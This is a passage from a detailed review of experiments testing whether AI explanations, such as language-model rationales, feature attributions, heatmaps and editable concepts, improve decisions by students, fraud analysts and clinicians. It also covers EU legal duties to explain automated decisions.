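The third study used ten LSAT questions and 80 students in four groups. ChatGPT-5 made all the predictions, and 60% of them were right.

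| What participants saw with the answer | Right advice followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The group that saw the model's rationales was significantly more accurate than every other group, and was the only one to beat the model alone. It was 24 percentage points more accurate than the group that saw only answers. By the team-accuracy formula, 16 of those points came from following correct advice more often and 8 from correcting more of the model's errors, so the rationales did not simply make people more compliant. Participants still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

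The prompt may partly explain the result. It had ChatGPT-5 write a sentence or two about each of the four options, so the output discussed the right answer even when the model had chosen a wrong one. This is closer to Miller's proposal to give people evidence about every option than to a defence of one answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons are easier to apply to verbal questions than to shapes. They acknowledge that the puzzle and LSAT studies also differed in their models, explanations and probabilities, so the cause remains uncertain.

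The study also had only 20 students in each group, all from science and engineering backgrounds. It had no group without advice, so it can't show complementary performance. The paper prints identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in error recovery, and one set is probably a copying error. The gain in accuracy is the better supported result because separate comparisons between groups also support it. The result supports one kind of written rationale but gives no support to local approximation, because nobody tested heatmaps or feature attributions on the LSAT questions.

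### Pooling the experiments

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 74 studies that compared people alone, models alone and the two together. On average, people working with a model did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the model, but worse than the model when it was more accurate. Whether the model explained its answers did not account for the differences in results between studies.

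In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same 74 studies and argue that this average is too pessimistic. People can learn when to trust a model if they find out the right answer after each case, but only 10 of the studies had conditions that gave such feedback. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

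Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between the team's score and that of the better partner alone, divided by the typical spread of scores, so it is positive when the team does better. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), so the team's advantage is uncertain. Studies without explanations provided no good evidence that feedback made a difference.

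This pattern is plausible, because feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But only 24 effects came from conditions with both, and none of the studies varied only the feedback, so studies that gave feedback may have had better results for some other reason.

The measure also compares the team with its better member, so a positive value does not show that the explanation helped. For example, in the experiments on beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues told participants after every item whether they were right. People who saw explanations outperformed both the model and people working alone, but so did people who saw only the model's answer and confidence, and by about as much.

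Feedback is also harder to provide at a bank. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and will never learn whether a rejected applicant would have. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

Another option is to keep the person's judgement independent of the model's and combine the two afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared a method of this kind with explained advice in 16 experimental conditions, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The independent method was more accurate in 11 conditions. It did worse only in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people judging alone did little better than chance. These results suggest that showing people explained advice often leaves some of their knowledge unused, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations.

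### How much could an explanation have added?

An explanation may fail to improve accuracy because it is poor, or because people already do nearly as well as the available information allows. Guo and colleagues distinguish these cases with three quantities. As before, R is the average payoff an ideal reasoner would get with the given information.

Theoretic value = R(features) − R(no information about the case)

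Human-complementary value = R(features) − R(people's decisions)

Behavioural value = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

The first is the room for improvement discussed earlier, measured from the best single policy for everyone. The second is measured from the decisions people make before they see the explanation, so it captures what they have not yet learned from the file. The third is the result of an experiment.

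Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants will repay. Approving everyone would be right 60% of the time, and an ideal reasoner with the files would be right 85% of the time. Officers who see the model's score but no explanation are right 80% of the time, and an ideal reasoner who knew only their decisions could do no better. The theoretic value is 25 percentage points (85 − 60), and the human-complementary value is 5 (85 − 80). If an explanation raises the officers' accuracy to 82%, its behavioural value is 2 points, which is small compared with 25 but is two fifths of what the officers could still gain.

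These limits assume that the file contains everything relevant that the officers know. Guo and colleagues suggest checking this by giving the ideal reasoner the officers' decisions as well as the file. If that improves its payoff, the officers must know something not in the file, and the limit is too low.

The method can also estimate how much information an explanation contains on its own, before anyone tests it on users. In an example with chest X-rays, an ideal reasoner who saw only a LIME or SHAP explanation gained less than one who saw only a similar earlier case. Both gained far less than one with the full patient data, so a doctor would still have to study the X-ray. For images and text, the results depend on how the researchers group similar cases. Every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who treated each one separately would seem to know all the answers.

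Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments: Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, and Bansal and colleagues' work on beer and book reviews. The table gives the behavioural values in percentage points.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words that mattered to the model | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
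| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0 to +1 | All include 0 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −2 to 0 | Lowest: −3 to −1 |

On the hotel reviews, people without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so they had a lot of room to improve. On the beer and book reviews, people's own decisions already reflected all the information in almost every explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method, applied beforehand, would have predicted the lack of improvement. A researcher could therefore test people without explanations first, and then choose a task or an explanation that leaves room for a benefit.

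The random highlighting complicates this account because it improved accuracy by seven points without showing why the model gave its answer. Highlighting the words that influenced the model improved accuracy by ten points, and the two intervals overlap. Any highlighting probably made the advice more persuasive, and following it more often would raise accuracy because the model was right 87% of the time and people alone were right about half the time. If so, most of the gain came from people following the advice more often, and the same highlighting could lower accuracy where the model is less accurate than its users.

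### What online participants can and cannot show

Experiments with online workers and students are a good way to test whether explanations change people's decisions, because the experimenter knows the right answers, controls how often the advice is wrong, and randomly assigns who sees an explanation. With hundreds of participants, an experiment can refute the general claim that a faithful explanation makes people better at spotting errors. It can also identify what goes wrong, as the test of a warning about unusual apartments did.

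The size of an effect in these experiments is harder to generalize to a bank or hospital. Cohen and colleagues chose difficult questions and made 40% of the advice wrong. Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews, and their participants spent about 17 seconds on each remaining review and earned five cents for a correct answer. A professional may get advice that is wrong less often, face ambiguous cases and have much more at stake.

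A participant judging a review reads the same text as the model, so these tasks also leave out the extra information that a loan officer may have. The last apartment experiment came closer to the officer's situation. Its model used only bathrooms and floor area, but participants could also see the number of bedrooms, which was enough to reveal the model's error. Without a warning, participants who saw the model's calculation used the number of bedrooms less than those who did not. However, this number was already on the screen, as one of eight, whereas an officer might go looking for a bank statement.

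Differences between participants may also explain why experiments disagree. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies and found contradictory results on whether people trust AI advice too readily and whether counterfactual explanations help. They blame poorly described tasks, tasks without a realistic context, and too little testing with the intended users. They recommend that researchers report how much participants know about the subject, about AI and about data analysis.

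Knowledge of the subject may matter even among lay people. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. When participants knew something about the task, showing how much each feature contributed to a prediction helped them understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and adjust their trust in it.

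## Do local explanations help professionals?

Fraud analysts review payments that a model has scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. Unlike most participants in online studies, they know the subject and handle such cases every day. Three experiments have tested feature attributions on this kind of work, all with researchers from the fraud-prevention company Feedzai. None found a clear improvement in decisions, although the company had no obvious interest in finding that explanations fail.

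### Eight versions of one chart

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews using five datasets, which covered maternal health, consumer credit, income, home-equity loans and real card payments. The screen always showed a risk score and the case details. In most reviews it also showed a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their own confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

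The charts looked alike but used eight different definitions of an absent feature. The table gives each version's effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and a ratio above 1 means the odds went up. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

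| What fills an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the possible range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from other cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| The same, but drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
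| Values from a counterfactual search | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the accuracy figures differs significantly from 1. The highest is 1.19, with a standard error of 0.23. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, a ratio of 1.19 would bring them to about 83%, with a plausible range of about 77% to 87%. A useful gain from one particular version therefore remains possible.

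The effect on confidence is clearer. If 40% of decisions came with strong confidence before, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 51%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But higher confidence does not necessarily mean overreliance, and accuracy did not measurably fall. More worryingly, as the error in the model's score grew, the odds of a right answer fell steeply (a ratio of 0.19), while confidence fell much less (0.80).

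The usual quality scores were a poor guide to which explanations people found clear. Filling absent features with zero scored best on the deletion test but produced the most confusing charts. The version based on a chosen range of scores did best on the insertion test and concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, but it also confused people. The clearest version tied for the worst insertion result. A bank that chose its explanations by these scores could easily have picked one of the two versions that people understood least.

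Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew machine learning well, but for every dataset, most participants said they knew nothing about its subject. The professionals were about 12% faster on a typical case but no more accurate. Five people are too few to show whether explanations affect professionals differently, so the two earlier experiments, which used only professionals, still matter.

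### The same three analysts, twice

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three analysts review payments to an online retailer, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts worked first with the payment details alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

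Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, brought the same analysts back to review payments they hadn't seen. This time about 15% were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and the analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

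| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per case | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
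| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2021 the score alone seemed to do harm, and explanations seemed to undo part of it. The analysts did best with no model at all, which a reader would miss by comparing only the second row with the three below it. The gain from explanations was also not statistically significant, as Jesus and colleagues report, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant. The artificial share of fraud may have caused some of the harm, because analysts who expect most payments to be honest will miss a lot of fraud when half the payments are fraudulent.

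The last column of the table uses a measure that counts money instead of mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent payment costs the retailer three times its value. Rejecting an honest one costs 0.8 times its value, partly because some customers pay another way and most come back. An honest payment that goes through is worth four times its value, including the customer's later purchases. So

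revenue lost = (3 × fraud approved + 0.8 × honest payments rejected) / (4 × all honest payments)

with every quantity in dollars. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than in any row of the table, but would lose about 13% of the revenue if all payments were of equal size. The analysts did better than that on money while doing worse on accuracy, which is why accuracy alone is a bad guide to this job.

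On the 2022 figures, the score saved almost half a minute per case without significantly changing the losses. Explanations added back 6 to 16 seconds and didn't reduce losses either. Sham explanations did about as well as real ones. The analysts noticed something was wrong with the shams and rated the information on the screen much lower, but their decisions barely changed.

Analysts also said they were sure of more of their decisions with LIME (36%) than with the score alone (24%). This extra confidence worried Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, but analysts here still passed about as many cases to senior colleagues as before.

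The study had only three analysts, and all of them went through the stages in the same order. Practice should have made them faster by the time they saw explanations, so the order is unlikely to explain why they slowed down. Comparisons between the explanation methods are less reliable, because SHAP came first and the sham explanations came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore that part of the screen. Each condition also had only about 75 fraudulent payments. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. That difference is not statistically significant, but it would matter to a retailer if it were real.

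In the 2021 experiment, a single feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations, while TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45%. A reason that appears in nearly every case gives an analyst little help in telling cases apart. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared the three methods' explanations with the features that analysts consider important for different kinds of fraud. LIME's explanations matched those features slightly less closely than the others did, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

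### Doctors with good and bad advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect doctors against a biased model. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

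Healthcare Dive reported that an ordinary model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with explanations. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) notes that explanations did not reduce the harm.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But users still had to recognise this as a fault. A patch of colour over a rib reveals the error only to someone who asks why a pneumonia model should rely on bone, and the hospital clinicians in this experiment were not radiologists.

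The type of explanation can also make a difference to people who read X-rays for a living. A study in 2022 had 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnose eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw boxes around the suspicious regions, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Average time on the advice |
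|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% | about 19 seconds |
| A typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% | about 23 seconds |

When the advice is right three quarters of the time, overall accuracy is 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples. The small difference on wrong advice could be chance. Physicians with boxes moved towards the advice faster whether it was right or wrong, so the gain may come more from readier agreement than from better checking. Non-radiologists benefited from boxes only when the tool's stated confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. No group received advice without an explanation, and radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand. The study therefore compares two idealised explanations, but does not show that either improves on advice alone or that a computed explanation would do as well.

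The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* included 13 studies of clinical performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and leaves out the size of each effect. The review also defines explanation broadly, so the 13 studies did not all test the same thing.

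Some of the favourable results come from tests that gave only correct advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, one of these tests, health professionals made better assessments with explanations. They may have improved because the explanations made them more likely to follow the advice, and the researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have a different effect.

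Language models have added a new kind of explanation to this research. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists did best when a model wrote out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use such lists routinely. The list may still have made its first entry look like the answer. This result is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the LSAT experiment in the previous section, that discussing several options protects people from a wrong one.

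### When heatmaps helped

The best evidence that local explanations help professionals comes from visual inspection. In 2024, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues published two preregistered experiments that compared a model's advice alone with the same advice plus a heatmap. Workers in an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 judgements about lung lesions in chest X-rays. Heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points in radiology (1.1 to 8.3). The participants were doing their usual kind of task, and both conditions included the model's advice, so the gains can be attributed to the heatmaps.

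A likely reason is that the heatmap pointed to something people could check by looking. If it highlights a solder joint, a factory worker can see whether the joint is faulty. If the joint is fine, the worker has a good reason to reject the warning. When an attribution shows a fraud analyst that a new delivery address raised the score, the analyst can confirm that the address is new, but this doesn't settle the case because honest customers also move house.

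Interviews about cancer staging suggest the same distinction within a single task. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared several kinds of explanation for a system that locates tumours on scans and works out how far the disease has spread. Highlighted regions helped radiologists verify individual lesions and spot some errors, but did not help them judge the rules that turned a set of lesions into a stage. An explanation that followed clinical reasoning gained more trust but took more effort to read.

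Showing professionals the evidence behind a prediction does not always make them measurably more accurate. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. The neurosurgeons were already good at the task, and once they had the prediction there may have been few errors left that a heatmap could help them fix. The heatmap's gain of 0.8 points lies just below the radiology experiment's interval of 1.1 to 8.3 points, and with only 35 readers the true gain could be well above or below 0.8, so the two results do not conflict strongly.

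Skill could also have the opposite effect. The clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations may have lacked the training to recognise what was wrong with them, whereas an inspector who has handled thousands of circuit boards knows what a good one looks like. Explanations may therefore help most when users can judge the highlighted evidence well but would often overlook it without help. This would explain the factory result, but no experiment has tested it by varying visibility and skill separately. Amarasinghe and colleagues give a related reason for their null result. They suspect that the fraud model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so its explanations would have added little.

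### Who sees explanations at work

Most companies built their explanation tools for engineers rather than for people like the fraud analysts. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations for a study published in 2020. They found that the main users were machine-learning engineers, who used explanations to find faults in models before anyone else relied on the output. Practice may have changed since then, but a SHAP chart on a decision-maker's screen is often a tool made for developers.

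Health professionals say they want explanations. The review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* found that they cared more about explanations of single outputs than about how a model works overall. They wanted to know which features mattered, how certain the result was, and which earlier cases were similar. Of seven medical-imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, four linked explanations to greater trust. But as the fraud analysts' ratings showed, neither a wish for explanations nor greater trust predicts better decisions.

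When Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the analysts, they said the attributions helped them find the parts of a file worth reading. But they also wanted to know how the highlighted features related to their company's past decisions, and whether the values were accurate. They suggested that the software use the explanation to rearrange the screen and put the relevant details first. In the experiment, the attributions were an extra panel to read, which is consistent with the longer review times.

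Whether professionals engage with a model's output also depends on how their department works. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgements and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Only one department regularly used the results in its final judgements. Its radiologists took the time to work out how the tool might have reached its result and compared that with their own view. Radiologists in the other two departments mostly set the results aside. An explanation might have shortened the work of interpreting a result, but a radiologist who has no time for that work would probably not read the explanation either.

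Professionals can sometimes catch errors without an explanation. At a US child-welfare agency, a technical fault gave staff incorrect risk scores for some reported families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the agency's records of real decisions and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, whereas participants in experiments on reviews and puzzles lack such extra information. The agency's records do not show whether a list of reasons for each score would have helped staff catch more errors or led them to accept some of the wrong scores they overrode.

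### What the law requires

The law treats people who use a system separately from people it affects. Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act concern the users of high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system.

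Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a Shapley chart or any other particular method. Adding a chart to meet Article 13 might make Article 14 harder to meet if the chart raised confidence without improving decisions, as several did in the 2026 fraud experiment. Developers could better meet both articles by giving clear information about the kinds of case in which the model fails.

The Act lists the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the same entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the loan officer's software is on the list and the fraud analysts' software generally is not. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

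Article 86 instead gives a right to the person affected. Anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation, which must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A feature attribution would cover only the score, not the bank's threshold or the officer's part in the decision. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains Articles 13 and 14, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so the postponement probably affects it in practice. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one.

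EU law already requires explanations of automated decisions based on personal data. On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said a formula or a description of every computational step would not be enough, since neither is concise or easy to understand. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

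This right covers automated decisions, but it can apply even when a loan officer is involved. In a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court decided that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank whose officers follow nearly every recommendation may therefore owe applicants more explanation than one whose officers exercise real judgement.

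The court also suggested that it may be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Such explanations may also suit patients. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual ones.

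## Do concepts and interaction improve decisions?

When a bank replaces a plain risk score with named concepts that its officers can change, the officers get both more information and a way to interact with it. If their decisions improve, either change could be the reason. Separating the two effects requires three groups: one sees only the model's answer, a second also sees the concepts, and a third can also change them. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the added information, and comparing the second and third measures the effect of interaction.

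### Seeing the concepts

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 online participants, comparing all three groups plus one that worked without help. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people told Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows in photographs. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

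Each model used six concepts. Deciding whether an email has an "operational tone" takes more judgement than spotting a striped chest in a photograph of a bird. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails.

| What participants saw | Emails right | Sparrows right | Right on sparrows the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
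| No help | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On the emails, all three supported groups did better than people working alone but did not differ significantly from one another. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of the emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. But the model was wrong about only one email in five, so this 13-point gain adds less than three percentage points to overall accuracy.

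On the sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone, while the group with only the model's answer did not. But neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the group with only the answer, so this does not show that the concepts made the difference. The gain over working alone came from birds the model identified correctly. On the birds it got wrong, the averages imply that people working alone were right roughly 69% of the time and people with changeable concepts 60%. That difference was not significant, but there is no sign that concepts protected people from the model's errors.

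Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most useful when people find the task difficult and can easily see whether each concept is present. Their two experiments fit this conclusion, but the models in them also differed in how well they detected concepts. In a test on 1,000 emails, the email model detected only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply. Participants may have gained little from the email concepts because the concepts were vague, because the model often missed them, or because people already knew what a fraudulent email looks like.

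The researchers also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, so that participants could not identify fraud from a clue that the model lacked. This isolates the effect of the concepts better, but it also excludes the kind of extra information that gives a loan officer a reason to overrule a model.

Furby and colleagues tested concepts on blackjack with 104 lay players, mostly university staff and students. A model advised them to take another card, stop or surrender. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Half of the players had a model that had matched the recommended strategy about 99% of the time in tests. The other half had a model that had matched it only about 81% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on cards with a different design for aces and sevens.

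Players who saw only the advice made the recommended move 84.6% of the time with the accurate model and 78.1% of the time with the worse one. With fixed concepts, these figures were 91.0% and 81.4%. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only on a one-tailed test, which tests only for a benefit. Each group had just 13 players.

The blackjack concepts gave players no information that they could not read from the cards, but they may have drawn attention to the cards that matter. They also made players agree with the model more often, which alone could improve an inexperienced player's moves.

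Concepts might also teach people to decide better on their own. In *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), as Bogani and colleagues describe it, participants played a game alone, then with explanations, and then alone again. Concept-based explanations improved their play between the first and last sessions in both games tested. With 15 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The result is more relevant to training a new loan officer than to helping one decide a current application. It is not evidence about interaction, because the players could not change the concepts.

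### Changing the concepts

In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, participants with fixed concepts saw the same information as those who could change them, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of interaction. Both groups classified 83% of the emails correctly, and they classified 82% and 83% of the sparrows correctly. Being able to change the concepts therefore made little or no difference to accuracy on average.

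However, about a third of the people who could change a concept never did (31 of 87 in the email experiment and 30 of 86 in the sparrow experiment). Without these inactive participants, accuracy on the sparrows rises from 83% to 86%, which is significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). Error recovery rises from 60% to 65%. Leaving them out changes nothing on the emails.

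The 86% figure is hard to interpret because people chose whether to use the concepts. Those who clicked on them may have been more careful or more interested in birds, and might have done better whichever screen they saw. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same exclusion did not improve accuracy on the emails. Their argument is partly convincing, but care may help more when people can find the answer by looking closely at a photograph than when they must judge whether an email has an operational tone.

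The inactive participants' results also suggest self-selection. If all 86 people averaged 83% and the 56 active ones averaged 86%, the other 30 must have averaged about 77%. They saw the same concepts as the group that could not change them, which averaged 82%, so they should have scored about the same if they were otherwise typical. Thirty people are too few to be sure, but we would expect this gap if the less careful participants left the concepts alone. An experimenter could avoid this self-selection by requiring a randomly chosen group to confirm or change every concept before answering.

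People who used the feature mostly used it sensibly. In the sparrow experiment, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had detected correctly. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Participants were also right on 88% of the sparrows for which they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% of the others. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between active and inactive people, and the two sets of birds may also have differed.

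An exploratory analysis suggests one way interaction could help. When the model made more errors in detecting a sparrow's concepts, people who could not change the concepts tended to reject its correct answers more often. People who could change them showed no such tendency. A birdwatcher who can correct "striped chest" and see that the answer stays the same has less reason to reject it. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the tendency was not significant within either group, and no bird had more than two detection errors.

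In both experiments, participants who changed concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice than those who saw only the answer. On the sparrows, their typical rating was 4 out of 7, compared with 5. The participants who changed concepts were also the most accurate, so a bank that judged such a tool by its officers' trust in it could reject a version that helped them.

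Bogani and colleagues also excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 had been working without help. If the people who failed were careless, removing them made the group without help unusually careful, which would make the model's support look less useful than it was. After the first 400 recruits, the researchers stopped assigning people entirely at random and filled the groups that had too few people, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone.

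### When people correct the model

Koh and colleagues simulated concept interventions by replacing the model's concept values with the true ones, which made its answers more accurate. Furby and colleagues tested whether this also happens when people make the changes. They asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of the photographs correctly. Clinicians saw its 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider, and half of them also saw saliency maps.

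The clinicians' changes generally made the concept values more accurate, but the model's recomputed diagnoses were usually no better and sometimes worse. One reason may be that people and models use concepts differently. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), cited by Furby and colleagues, found that people varied widely in the concepts they identified, and that a model did worse with those concepts than with its own. The clinicians also changed only two or three concepts per photograph, and Verghese and colleagues showed that correcting some concepts while leaving others wrong can push the model's answer in the wrong direction.

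The clinicians' own diagnoses were right 78.3% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the model's. No group worked without the model, so the experiment cannot show whether the model helped. Clinicians who moved the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Accuracy was 81.7% with saliency maps and 75.0% without, but with six people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

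The clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time on the 32 photographs for which they moved a slider, and 82% of the time on the other 88. Furby and colleagues interpret the lower rate as better-calibrated trust because it is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But a clinician has most reason to move a slider when the diagnosis already looks wrong, so the lower rate may reflect doubts the clinicians had before they moved it. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also does not mean that the clinicians agreed when the model was right.

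When blackjack players changed concepts by moving a slider, their move matched the model's final advice more often (83% of the time) than its original advice (77%). Players may have been persuaded by the advice, or they may have adjusted the sliders until it matched the move they already had in mind. Players who changed concepts did not make significantly more correct moves. Among players without saliency maps, those who used the sliders were right 84.3% of the time with the worse model, compared with 75.7% for those who left them alone. With the accurate model, slider users were right 83.8% of the time and the others 86.6%. Among players who also had saliency maps, slider users were right 86.6% of the time with the worse model and the others 83.5%, while both groups were right 83.4% of the time with the accurate model. It would make sense for sliders to help more with the worse model, which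 leaves more errors to correct, but the groups are far too small to establish this.

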